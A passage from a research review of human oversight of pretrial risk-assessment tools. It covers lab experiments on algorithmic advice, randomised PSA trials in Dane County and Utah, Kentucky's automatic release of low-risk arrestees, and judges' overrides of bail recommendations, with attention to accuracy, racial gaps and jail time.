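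In the bail task, participants averaged 0.750 without a score, 0.774 with the score shown as a plain number, and 0.782 when they made their own prediction before seeing it. The tool alone averaged 0.803. About 32 percent of these defendants had missed court or faced a new arrest, so someone who answered 30 percent for every defendant would have averaged 0.78. Unaided participants did worse than that, and those who saw the score roughly matched it at best. Participants may have benefited from the score largely by learning how common violations are. That would help explain why the predict-first group's initial predictions, made before seeing the score for each case, were better than those of the group that never saw a score.

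Learning the outcomes made participants' predictions worse. Those who learned them averaged 0.751 in the bail task, no better than participants without a score. After the first case, many began to answer 0 or 100 percent, apparently because each outcome was either yes or no. The Brier score penalizes such answers heavily when they are wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suspect that immediate feedback had the opposite effect in a 2018 study by Dressel and Farid, in which lay people predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Feedback may improve yes-or-no predictions but worsen probability estimates.

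Participants did not learn when to trust the tool, even when its score was presented better. Of the ten combinations of task and condition with a score, only one (explanations in the loan task) led participants to rely more on the score when it was more accurate. In three of the five bail conditions, they relied on it less when it was more accurate. Some of this failure is unavoidable, because part of any tool's error is due to chance.

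In every version of the bail task, participants' average departure from the score differed between Black and white defendants. The gap was 2.3 percentage points among participants who saw the score as a plain number, 4.1 points among those who learned the outcomes, and 0.6 points among those who made their own prediction before seeing the score. Green and Chen could not make the same comparison for loans because the loan data did not record race.

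Asking reviewers to decide before they see the score therefore looks like the most promising of these changes, because it improved accuracy and reduced the racial gap. However, reviewers would have to judge each case twice, which would lengthen a busy court's queue.

The experiments provide little evidence about how long a careful review takes. Half the participants in the first study finished within 12 minutes, including the tutorial and surveys, so they spent an average of less than half a minute on each defendant. They had little reason to go slower, because the bonus for perfect predictions was $2, and predicting as well as the tool earned only about ten cents more than predicting as well as the average unaided participant. Neither study varied the time allowed, so neither tests Bartolucci and Vivo's prediction that reviewers will check less carefully as a queue grows.

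### Anchors and the freedom to adjust

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) found a much weaker response to advice than Green and Chen did in their first study, where participants gave the score more weight than their own judgment. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants in Grgić-Hlača's study changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The two results may differ less than they seem to, because a person whose first answer already agrees with the advice has no reason to change it.

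People can also be influenced by a score even when few answers change. In one online experiment, 225 people predicted whether 40 Florida defendants would reoffend within two years. They were right 54 percent of the time without the COMPAS score and 51 percent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. COMPAS itself was right 65 percent of the time. A written warning about possible racial bias, modelled on one recommended by Wisconsin's Supreme Court, made no significant difference.

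In a follow-up, the researchers lowered each defendant's score by three points for one group and raised it by three for another, within the limits of the scale. The first group gave the defendants an average risk rating of 3.9, and the second gave the same defendants 6.0. This is anchoring, the tendency to start from a number one has just seen and adjust too little. The false scores had this effect even though the real scores had not made people more accurate. A reviewer who knows only what is in a short profile therefore offers little protection against a faulty tool.

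Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested whether people would correct an algorithm's mistakes if they could. In Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, they describe a 2021 experiment in which 292 students at ETH Zurich predicted how well strangers had done on a maths test. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from other people. The two sources gave almost identical estimates, and the students knew that they were equally accurate on average.

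When the students had to accept the estimate unchanged, they chose the model 66 percent of the time. Letting them adjust it raised that by 7 percentage points, so human oversight made people more willing to use the algorithm. But their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and tended to change them by less, which is roughly the opposite of what useful review requires. However, the students had only a short profile of each stranger, so they had little basis for recognising a large error.

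The published accounts of the anchoring and adjustment experiments do not compare responses by race.

### Experts with a full file

All of these participants were lay people or students working from brief descriptions. A more recent experiment suggests that professionals with a full file may be harder to sway. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They built two models that were about equally accurate overall but placed more than 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

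Applicants whose admissions officers saw the more favourable of two models' scores were not meaningfully more likely to get in, even when the scores differed widely. The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and information about each applicant's background, and no applicant was automatically admitted or rejected because of a score.

This is compatible with the anchoring result, because an admission decision is a much less sensitive measure than a risk rating. At a very selective university, most applicants are probably far from the borderline, so a score could shift an officer's impression without changing the decision. Admissions also have no agreed right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the scores should have changed the officers' decisions. Bail judges fall somewhere between the two groups. They have professional experience and more information than a short profile,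 but often only a few minutes per case.

### The Dane County trial

Earlier studies of real judges mostly compared decisions before and after courts adopted a risk tool, or asked judges about imaginary defendants. In before-and-after comparisons, other reforms may explain some of the change. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies. The pooled odds of incarceration were 37 percent lower with a risk tool, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

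Dane County, Wisconsin, introduced the PSA through a randomised trial, which provided stronger evidence (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*). A clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. The judge received a printout with the PSA scores, a recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the last digit of the case number was even. Prosecutors could not manipulate the numbers because only the clerk knew which came next.

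All the judges also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Defence lawyers sometimes described the person's job, family and ties to the area, and prosecutors sometimes added details about the arrest or criminal record. These judges therefore had some of the outside information, U, that the laboratory participants lacked.

The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Imai and colleagues analysed the first year, using only each person's first arrest in the study, which left 1,891 cases. The main choice was between cash bail and a signature bond, the county's term for release on recognizance. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, give the following counts:

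| | PSA recommended a signature bond | PSA recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without the PSA: signature bond | 510 | 195 |
| Judge without the PSA: cash bail | 89 | 149 |
| Judge with the PSA: signature bond | 543 | 162 |
| Judge with the PSA: cash bail | 70 | 173 |

Judges who had not seen the PSA made the decision it would have recommended in 70 percent of cases, compared with just under 76 percent for those who had, so seeing it raised agreement by only about six percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70 percent as the rate at which judges followed the PSA, but in these counts it is the rate of agreement among judges who had not seen it. Seeing the PSA did not change the overall level of leniency, as judges issued 705 signature bonds in each group.

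### Measuring errors when some outcomes are missing

A judge in this trial can err by giving a signature bond to someone who then offends or misses court, or by imposing cash bail on someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. The records show only the first kind of error, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found a way to compare the two groups' total error rates.

Let q be the share of all defendants who would offend if they received a signature bond. Let a be the share who receive one and offend, and b the share who receive one and do not. Court records contain a and b but not q. The share wrongly given cash bail is (1 − q) − b, so the total error rate is a + (1 − q) − b. Because assignment was random, q should be the same in both groups apart from chance, so it cancels when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's. The change in errors is then the change in a minus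 the change in b.

In Imai and colleagues' counts for new crimes, 211 of the 943 defendants in cases without the PSA received a signature bond and offended, and 494 received one and did not offend. With the PSA, the figures were 202 and 503 out of 948. The share who received a bond and offended fell by about one percentage point, and the share who received one and did not offend rose by slightly less than one, so the error rate fell by just under two points.

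That difference could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data, found no significant change in judges' errors for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They describe the estimates as relatively precise, but a rough calculation from the raw counts for new crimes gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. The trial rules out a dramatic improvement, but it could easily have failed to detect a reduction of 4 or 5 errors in every 100 cases, which would matter a great deal to a court.

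The same uncertainty affects the results by race and gender. Imai and colleagues found no substantial effect on racial differences. In their counts, without the PSA, white defendants were about 4 percentage points more likely than non-white defendants to receive a signature bond, and with it they were about 1 point more likely. With the PSA, the share of women receiving one rose from 79 to 84 percent, while the share of men fell from 74 to 72 percent. Imai and colleagues treat the gender difference as only suggestive. Green and Chen found racial gaps of one or two points, which a trial of this size could not detect, so these results do not contradict theirs.

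The design may also have hidden part of the PSA's effect. The same judges decided cases in both groups. In Green and Chen's experiment, participants who predicted first got better at their initial predictions after seeing scores for other cases. If Dane County's judges learned in the same way, their decisions without the printout would have become more like their decisions with it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the county's data to simulate how assigning cases differently could change the estimated effect.

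The results also cover a limited group, because the trial took place in one county with few judges and the main analyses leave out repeat arrests. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) reports that 968 of 4,445 people in a larger version of the data had at least two cases, and notes that first arrests may not represent later ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only about 40 percent of the enrolled cases and presented their results as an illustration of the method. The research team summarised the full trial for the county in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024).

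A judge decided every case in both groups, so the trial measures the effect of giving a judge a score, not the effect of requiring a judge to review one, and it does not estimate review delay.

### Would the PSA have done better alone?

A judge decided every case, but Ben-Michael and colleagues could partly work out what would have happened if the county had followed every PSA recommendation. They knew the recommendation in each case, including those in which the judge never saw it.

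In the group without the printout, the PSA recommended cash bail for 344 people, or 36 percent, while judges imposed it on 238, or 25 percent. Whether the PSA or the judges made more errors of harshness depends on the cases where they disagreed. Judges gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and the records show how those people behaved. Judges also imposed cash bail on 89 people for whom the PSA recommended a signature bond, and nobody knows how they would have behaved with one. Even if all 89 would have behaved, the PSA would have made more of these errors as long as more than 89 of the 195 behaved.

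Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined version of this reasoning and found that the PSA alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often than judges did. They found no clear reduction in errors of leniency to offset this. The pattern was strongest for non-white defendants. For white defendants, the difference was not statistically significant when the outcome was a missed court date or a new crime. Replacing judges with the PSA might therefore have widened a racial gap in this court.

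How bad this is depends on how one weighs the errors. For missed court dates, judges clearly do better than the PSA if needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For new violent crime, they clearly do better if needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as the crime. Below those weights, the data don't show that either does better. The violent-crime result is less impressive than it sounds. Only about 5 percent of defendants were charged with a new violent crime, so by that measure almost any cash bail counts as an error, and the harsher decision-maker is very likely to do worse.

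These results are a good reason not to remove Dane County's judges and follow the PSA in every case. The judges corrected many recommendations that were too harsh, which fits the earlier calculation that review is easier to justify for recommendations to detain. The results provide much less evidence about automatic release, which would use only the recommendations for lenient treatment. Judges without the printout overrode 89 of those 599 recommendations, and we cannot tell from the trial whether those decisions were right.

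The scores are also not necessarily the source of the harshness, since a more lenient table for turning them into recommendations would have produced fewer needless recommendations of cash bail. Changing the algorithm might not help if its inputs stay the same. When Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model, its recommendations were also harsher and less accurate than the judges' decisions. A newer model might use those inputs better, but it would still lack information about what the lawyers said at the hearing.

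Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the best way to combine the judge and the tool. For new crimes, the best rule they found was to show judges the PSA only when both main scores were fairly high and the tool flagged a risk of violence. This rule would have prevented only about one error per 100 cases, compared with never showing the PSA.

### Harsher judges in Utah

A second trial of the PSA found the opposite relationship between judge and tool. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties, where judges again saw the PSA in a randomly chosen set of cases. These judges made the initial decision without a hearing. They logged into an online system, read the charges, a police officer's account and any criminal records they chose to look up, and decided on bail while checking whether the arrest had been justified. This could save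 hours because the court doesn't have to wait for a sitting, but the defendant and the lawyers have no chance to speak.

The PSA recommended release without cash bail for about two thirds of these people. Of those, judges released only 20 percent without cash bail when they had not seen the recommendation and 28 percent when they had. The share of all defendants released without cash bail rose from 18 to 24 percent. With about 5,000 people in each group, this increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

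In both trials, judges agreed with the PSA about six percentage points more often when they saw it. In Dane County the number of signature bonds did not change, because seeing the PSA made some decisions harsher and others more lenient. In Utah, judges who disagreed with the PSA were usually harsher than it was, so greater agreement meant more people were released. Replacing judges with the PSA would have increased cash bail in Dane County and greatly reduced it in Utah. The case against replacing judges in one court therefore cannot be applied to another without knowing how harsh the other court's judges and recommendations are.

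Utah's judges may have had some reason for their caution. Among defendants whom the PSA recommended releasing, but whose judges had not seen the assessment, 14 percent of those given cash bail had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with about 10 percent of those released without cash bail. The judges may have spotted extra risk in the files, or paying bail or spending time in jail may have made reoffending more likely. Still, 86 percent of the defendants whom the judges treated more harshly than the PSA recommended had no new arrest or citation in those two years.

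Imai and colleagues had the same files as the judges, so they could estimate more than they could in Dane County. They compared people with similar files who received different decisions to estimate what would have happened under the other decision. This assumes that judges acted on nothing outside the files, such as memories of a defendant from an earlier case. They did not find that the PSA improved decisions under every set of values. The more harm they assumed cash bail does in itself, the more often decisions made with the PSA were better than those made without it.

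## Kentucky's release of low-risk arrestees without a judge

Neither the Wisconsin nor the Utah trial measured what people lose by waiting for a judge. The closest thing to a measurement comes from Kentucky, which phased in a programme called Administrative Release between 2013 and 2017. It allowed court staff to release some people from jail on recognizance without asking a judge. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) compared people who qualified with people who did not, before and after the change.

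### The telephone call

Before the programme, everyone arrested in Kentucky waited for a court officer to present their case to a judge, usually by telephone and within 24 hours of booking. Prosecutors had no say in this first decision, though they do in most states.

The judge had three main options. Release on recognizance carried no financial condition. Unsecured bail let the person leave without paying, but they might owe a set sum if they missed court or committed a new offence. Money bail required payment before release. Albright (2022), in an earlier version of *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, found that judges chose money bail in 54 percent of all cases, unsecured bail in 27 percent and recognizance in 17 percent. Kentucky had banned commercial bail companies in 1976, so people had to pay the whole amount themselves or get it from someone they knew.

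The programme removed only the call to the judge. An officer still had to collect the information and calculate the score, but could then release anyone who qualified. The time saved was therefore all delay caused by the judge's review.

### Who qualified

Statewide rules from January 2017 set three conditions for release without a judge. The case had to begin with an ordinary new arrest rather than, for example, a warrant for missing court. Every charge had to be on a list of non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours, such as shoplifting, disorderly conduct or driving without insurance. The person also had to score below 8 on a combined PSA scale, which adds the scores for missing court and for a new arrest and runs from 2 to 12. Someone under 23 who had missed court once in the past two years and had served a sentence for a misdemeanour would score 8 and go to a judge.

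The charge list excluded far more people than the score did. About 75 percent of cases had a low enough score, but only 34 percent had eligible charges, and 21 percent met all three conditions. The results therefore apply to minor charges and don't show what would happen if a court released people with low scores and serious charges. A binding rule can also be strict, and Louisiana has used one to exclude people from parole based on their scores.

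### How the comparison works

Albright separated the programme's effect from other changes over the same years by subtracting the change among ineligible people from the change among eligible people in the same county (a difference-in-differences design). In the counties that joined in January 2017, for example, release on recognizance rose from 20 to 90 percent of eligible cases and hardly changed for ineligible cases, an effect of about 70 percentage points. The full analysis covers 136,917 cases in 99 of Kentucky's 120 counties, from six quarters before each county joined to three quarters after.

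The design assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the programme. Their rates of release on recognizance did move in parallel before it began. Albright also looked for signs that police had changed charges, or that officers had changed scores, to steer people into or out of the programme, and found none. The number of arrests did not change, so there was no sign that easier release had encouraged more offending.

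Another risk is that the programme affected the ineligible group. Judges might have become harsher towards the people they still saw, or decided cases faster because they had fewer. Exempting 21 percent of cases could dramatically shorten the wait for everyone else, according to the queueing arithmetic in the theory section. But in Kentucky, the pattern of jail time for ineligible people stayed the same. Perhaps the judges had no real backlog, and the wait depended mainly on when an officer made the call.

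### What changed

Albright's main estimates for eligible people were:

| Outcome | Before the programme | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Release on recognizance | 19.8% | +50.5 points |
| Money bail | 32.9% | −20.6 points |
| Release within one day | 76.6% | +13.7 points |
| Average time in jail | 48.9 hours | −42%, or about 20.7 hours |
| Missed a court date | 10.7% | +3.3 points |
| New arrest before the case ended | 8.4% | +0.7 points, not statistically significant |

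The effect on bail was unusually large because judges could not override the rule. Under its 2011 bail law, Kentucky had already tried giving judges advice they could override, and a Philadelphia reform that left officials their discretion raised release on recognizance by only 11 percentage points. The Kentucky figure would probably be even higher with better records, because Albright had to infer who was eligible and counted some people arrested on warrants with bail already set, which officers could not waive.

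In one year, the programme saved about 223,000 hours in jail, or 25.5 years, and led to about 364 more missed court dates. That is 26 days of jail avoided for each extra missed date. The 26 days are a total across about 30 people. The rate of missed dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, or one more for every 30 eligible people, who spent an average of 20.7 fewer hours in jail each.

The estimate for new arrests is less certain. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 1.7 points, which would be a fifth of the original rate. The estimated rise of 0.3 points for violent offences could also be due to chance.

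The estimate of hours may also be inaccurate if a few stays are very long, because Albright used a method that roughly averages each person's percentage change, then applied the result to the mean stay. Suppose three people spend 10 hours each in jail and a fourth spends 160. If a reform halves the three short stays and doesn't change the long one, the method gives a fall of about 40 percent, but total jail time falls by only 8 percent.

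The share of people released at any point before their case ended rose by 6 percentage points, so Kentucky's programme shortened some long stays. If those additional people would otherwise have spent two weeks in jail, their release alone would cut the average stay by about 20 hours. The 20.7-hour figure is therefore plausible, but less certain than the increase in release within a day.

### How much of this was waiting for a judge?

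The programme let people leave without waiting for a judge, and it also removed bail that some of them could not pay. Removing bail would have reduced jail time even if judges had answered the telephone immediately.

In jail records from before the programme, 92 percent of eligible people released on recognizance and 87 percent of those given unsecured bail left jail within a day, compared with 49 percent of those given money bail. Money bail averaged only $360 across the eligible group, counting those who owed nothing.

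To separate the two effects, Albright compared counties that had relied mostly on money bail for minor charges with counties that had relied mostly on unsecured bail. Bail practices vary widely within Kentucky. In 2018, 5 percent of all cases in McCracken County ended in release without money bail, against 68 percent in Martin County, according to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, a think tank that favours bail reform. Where the programme mainly replaced unsecured bail, people could already leave without paying, so any faster release should come from skipping the judge. The method assumes that each kind of change had the same effect in every county.

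For every 100 people who moved from money bail to release on recognizance, 47 more left within a day, compared with 12 more for every 100 who moved from unsecured bail. About 21 percent of eligible people moved from money bail and 30 percent from unsecured bail, so money bail accounts for about 9.6 percentage points of the rise in one-day release and unsecured bail for about 3.6. By this estimate, a little over a quarter of the rise came from speed alone.

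That estimate is probably too low, because people given money bail had also waited for a judge. If skipping the judge helped them as much as it helped the others, speed accounts for just under half of the rise.

Release within a day is also a poor measure of short delays, because a person who leaves after 5 hours instead of 20 counts as released within a day in both cases. Total hours would capture the difference, but Albright does not divide those between faster processing and cheaper bail. We can make a rough estimate by assuming that about 70 percent of eligible people skipped the judge, since that share was released on recognizance under the programme. If each saved 6 hours, faster processing would explain about 4 hours of the 20.7-hour reduction. If each saved 12, it would explain about 8. To explain most of the reduction, each would have to have saved about 15 hours, which is unlikely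 because the whole process had a 24-hour limit and the officer's work used up part of it.

Most of the extra missed court dates came from dropping money bail. Among 100 people who moved from money bail, about 12 more missed court and about 5 more faced a new arrest, although the second figure is only weakly significant. Among 100 who moved from unsecured bail, about 3 more missed court and there was almost no change in new arrests, and neither result is statistically distinguishable from zero. This second group would have left without paying anyway, so skipping the judge meant faster release with no clear increase in missed court dates or new arrests.

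Money bail seems to have worked partly by giving people a reason to return to court. If it had worked only by keeping people in jail, more than 70 percent of those newly released would have had to miss court, about seven times the rate among people whom judges had released on recognizance. A court could keep this incentive without making people wait for a judge by setting money bail on a fixed schedule, though those who couldn't pay would remain in jail.

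### What the judges knew

Before the programme, 10.5 percent of the eligible people whom judges released on recognizance missed court. Afterwards, the rate among eligible people released on recognizance was 17.3 percent. This larger group contained two kinds of people: those whom judges would have released on recognizance anyway, about 26 percent of the total, and those released that way only because of the rule, about 74 percent. If the first kind still missed court at the old rate, the rate x for the second kind follows from

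0.173 = 0.26 × 0.105 + 0.74 × x

which gives x = 19.7 percent. The people judges had chosen were therefore about half as likely to miss court as those the rule added. Both groups were free on the same terms, so the difference comes from who they were and not from the type of bail.

The true gap may be smaller. Missed court dates among eligible people rose by about 5 points, but the programme accounts for only 3.3 of those points in the main estimate, so some of the increase probably came from a trend that affected everyone. If the rate of missed dates among people judges chose to release had followed that trend, it would have been about 12 percent, and the other group's would have been about 19 percent.

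The judges' reviews did carry information, then, but the tool's score may already have contained it. The rule treated everyone with a combined score from 2 to 7 alike, so judges could have produced the same pattern by granting recognizance to people who scored 2 and setting bail for people who scored 7. A lower cut-off for automatic release could make that distinction without a telephone call to a judge. Only a comparison of people with equal scores would show whether judges had noticed anything beyond the score.

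The judges attached a financial condition to about four in five eligible people, including many who would have come to court without one. Albright estimates that 6.5 percent of the people the programme spared a condition missed court as a result, and that a condition would have made no difference to whether the other 93.5 percent appeared.

### Race and employment

Before the programme, judges set money bail for eligible Black defendants more often than for eligible white defendants, a gap of 10 percentage points. Under the programme this gap fell to 2 points, and the racial gap in release before the end of the case fell from 5.6 points to 1.2. Neither gap changed much among ineligible people, who still went before a judge.

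Some of the original gap counts as added bias, since the programme's rule recommended the same treatment for everyone in the group. Some may have come from differences in scores within the eligible range, or from Black and white defendants living in counties with different release practices. Automatic release removes the gap whatever its cause, at least for people who qualify.

The court records do not include income, so Albright obtained permission to use employment data. The gap in money bail between unemployed and employed people fell from 8.4 points to 0.7, and the gap in release fell from 12 points to 3.5. Before the programme, unemployed people with minor charges and low scores had been less likely to be released than employed people who failed the eligibility test.

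Only about a fifth of cases qualified for release without a judge, so the 8-point fall in the racial gap among them narrowed the gap across all arrests by less than 2 points. Black people were slightly less likely to qualify than white people (19.1 percent against 21.5 percent), mostly because they faced eligible charges less often. Among employed people, 20.6 percent qualified, compared with 18.1 percent of unemployed people.

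### The harm of a short stay in jail

Whether preventing one missed court date justifies 26 days in jail depends on how much harm a short stay does. Albright cites three studies (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang 2018; Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson 2017; Leslie and Pope 2017) as evidence that detention before trial leads to more convictions, as McKay also notes, and makes people less likely to hold a formal job or receive government benefits later.

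These studies compare people who stayed in jail with people who got out. Many of those who got out had also waited some hours for a bail decision, so the comparison doesn't measure the harm of that wait. The findings apply most directly to people held on a few hundred dollars of bail, and only loosely to people whose release is delayed by a few hours. A delay that short can still make someone miss a shift at work, but there is much less evidence on the harm it does.

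Surveys are another way to estimate the harm of short jail stays. Stevenson and Mayson (2022) asked people to compare being jailed with being the victim of a crime, and the median respondent considered three days in jail as bad as being robbed. Albright's point estimates imply 273 fewer days in jail for each additional arrest for violence, a trade-off the median respondent would easily accept. But respondents imagined themselves in both roles, and a voter who expects never to be arrested may weigh the two differently. It is also unclear whether dozens of people each losing a few hours suffer the same total harm as one person losing several days.

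The programme seems to have saved Kentucky a little money. Albright calculates that the state saved about $330,000 a year on jail, at about $36 a day, and spent about $216,000 more on hearings, at about $560 each. The programme would have saved nothing overall if the true reduction in jail time were less than two thirds of the estimate. These figures exclude the harm to the person in jail and the fine or warrant that can follow a missed court date.

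### Changes since 2017

In December 2017, Kentucky's Supreme Court replaced the combined score with limits on the separate PSA scores. It made a much larger change in April 2020 to reduce jail crowding during the COVID-19 pandemic. It extended automatic release to the lowest class of felony, if the charge was neither violent nor sexual and the person did not have a high risk score for new crime. Nine days later it limited the order to new arrests, excluding matters such as probation violations, according to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Supreme Court amends emergency release schedule* (2020).

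The emergency order also shortened the wait for arrestees whose cases still went to a judge. NKyTribune's *Kentucky Supreme Court extends suspension of in-person court services through May 31* reported that a judge had to consider these cases within 12 hours of arrest. The previous limit was 24 hours, according to Arnold Ventures' *Emptier Jails and Quicker Release*.

Spalding (2021), in *New Data Helps Pave the Way for Bail Reform in Kentucky*, reports that automatic releases between mid-April and the end of November rose from 15,281 in 2019 to 31,336 in 2020. The share rearrested rose from 8 to 11 percent, compared with a rise from 8 to 10 percent among people released by judges. Both kinds of release therefore had similar rearrest rates, even though automatic release now included felonies. This is much weaker evidence than Albright's, because the groups faced different charges and the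 pandemic changed both policing and crime.

The court later narrowed the emergency rules several times. In August 2021 it excluded people at high risk of missing court (Minton 2021, *Supreme Court releases order amending emergency release schedule*). Missed court dates were also the one clear drawback Albright found.

Kentucky still releases some arrestees without a judge. By 2023 the policy had a new name, the Pre-Arraignment Release Protocol, and the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Administrative Orders* lists amended versions from 2023, 2024 and 2025. It now covers people at low to moderate risk who face non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours or certain low-level felonies, according to the Kentucky Court of Justice's *Pretrial Services*. Officers have 24 hours from arrest to interview and assess each person, and those who do not qualify still go to a judge.

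## Judges who override bail recommendations

Before Kentucky began releasing some people without a judge, it advised judges to release more people. The legislature was responding to a decade of growth in the number of people behind bars. Its law, which took effect in June 2011, recommended no money bail for anyone with a low or moderate risk score and made no recommendation for people with high scores. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but Albright explains that a few words to the court officer on the telephone, such as "flight risk", were enough.

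The score came from the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions that the state used until it switched to the PSA in 2013. Scores ran from 0 to 24. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and most other factors added 1 or 2. Officers told judges only the risk level, which was low for 0 to 5 points, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 or more.

In about 90 percent of cases, the defendant had a low or moderate score and would have avoided money bail if judges had followed every recommendation. Before the law, only 32 percent of defendants avoided it. A recommendation that matched the judges' existing practice would have covered only scores below 4.

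The law raised the share of people with low and moderate scores who avoided money bail from 31 percent to about 46 percent. Judges were still overriding more than half of the recommendations, and the increase was just over a fifth of what full adherence would have produced.

The effect on release was even weaker. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, an early study of the law, Stevenson (2018) found only a small rise in the share of defendants released before trial. One likely reason is that some defendants who avoided money bail because of the law would have paid it and been released anyway. Stevenson also found that the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits, and that missed court dates and new offences increased.

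### Separating the recommendation from the score

The 2011 law introduced the recommendations and also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional. Some of the change could therefore have come from judges who were hearing the risk level for the first time.

Albright studied about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, excluding charges for which the same law told police to issue a citation instead of making an arrest. Albright reached the 15-point estimate by comparing people with low and moderate scores, who gained a recommendation, with people with high scores, who did not. Leniency rose by 10 to 20 percentage points at every score from 0 to 13. A 15-point rise from 31 percent is an increase of about half, but this is an upper limit on the effect of the recommendation because it includes any effect of the newly compulsory risk level.

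Albright looked at people close to the cut-off. Someone with a pending case (7 points), a missed court date (2), a misdemeanour conviction (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) scored 13, and the law recommended leniency. One felony conviction would have raised that score to 14, for which the law made no recommendation.

After the law, people just below this cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than people just above it. The recommendation cannot explain the whole gap, because people just above the cut-off are also rated high risk instead of moderate and more often have felony convictions. Both differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points attributable to the recommendation.

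This subtraction works fully only if judges heard the risk level as often before the law as they did afterwards. Albright checked by using the boundary between low and moderate scores, where the level changes but the recommendation does not:

| Gap in lenient bail between people just below and just above | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate–high boundary (the recommendation stops here) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
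| Low–moderate boundary (same recommendation on both sides) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

If the level influenced judges equally whenever they heard it, the second row implies that they had heard it in about 80 percent of cases before the law (7.9 divided by 9.9). The effect of being labelled moderate instead of high was then at most 8.1 points (6.5 divided by 0.8). The estimate for the recommendation could include up to one fifth of that, or 1.6 points, so the recommendation itself had an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points. Only 16 percent of people just above the cut-off avoided money bail, so this effect is a 30 to 40 percent increase in leniency for people near the cut-off.

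That range is more uncertain than it looks, because the data from before the law cover less than three months and the 80 percent figure has a margin of error. If judges had heard the level in only half of cases, the bottom of the range would be about zero by the same calculation.

A second test, which does not depend on this figure, uses the 7 percent of cases in which the defendant faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a tool to see that these defendants were low risk, yet the share who avoided money bail still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66 percent. This is good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without giving a judge new information about the defendant.

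Recommendations may have an even larger effect at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Albright cites work by Hausman (2024) showing that release rates there fell by half after the agency's tool stopped recommending release. But the tool's predictions changed at the same time, so the two effects cannot be separated.

### Who benefited from the law

The 2024 version of Albright's paper estimates that, among defendants with low and moderate scores, the law raised the share who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 for Black defendants. The main text of the 2025 version leaves out this comparison. Before the law, the two groups had similar rates of lenient bail. Afterwards, white defendants got lenient bail more often than Black defendants with the same scores, at every score level the recommendation covered. Above the cut-off, where there was no recommendation,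 the rates stayed similar.

If judges had followed every recommendation, Black defendants would still have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. Their scores were higher on average (6.4 against 5.3), mainly because more of them had missed court dates, felony convictions and convictions for violence on their records. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so about 6 points came from judges' overrides and count as added bias.

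Most of the racial difference in the law's effect came from which judge heard the case. Across the state, the law helped Black defendants about 8 points less than white defendants. When Albright allowed each judge to respond to the law differently, and so compared Black and white defendants before the same judge, the difference shrank to about 2 points, which could easily be due to chance. Judges may still have treated some Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, but the data are too imprecise to tell. Stevenson also found no change in racial disparities once she allowed each court to follow its own trend.

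Differing caseloads have the same effect across Kentucky. Black people make up less than 5 percent of defendants in over half of the state's counties, but more than 30 percent in a handful of others. Albright measured the responses of 114 judges who had each made at least 50 bail decisions before the law and 50 after it. For every additional 10 points in the Black share of a judge's caseload, the judge's response to the law was about 4 points smaller.

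The law left Black defendants better off than before but widened the gap between them and white defendants. Someone who mainly wants to reduce money bail could reasonably call it a partial success, while someone who mainly wants equal treatment could call it a failure.

### Testing whether overrides are right

Kentucky's judges might have had good reasons for overriding so many recommendations, and comparing how often they were lenient cannot show whether they did. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) tested the quality of overrides directly in a large mid-Atlantic US city, one of the first places in the country to adopt a pretrial risk tool. Judges there see a recommendation to release or detain each defendant, and they often override it for both low-risk and high-risk people.

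A judge may override a tool because the judge has different values or a different view of who is risky. To test only the judge's view of risk, the study compares each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, starting with those who have the lowest risk scores. If a judge and the algorithm each release 70 percent of defendants, and fewer of those the judge releases miss court or face a new arrest, the judge is better than the algorithm at telling who is risky.

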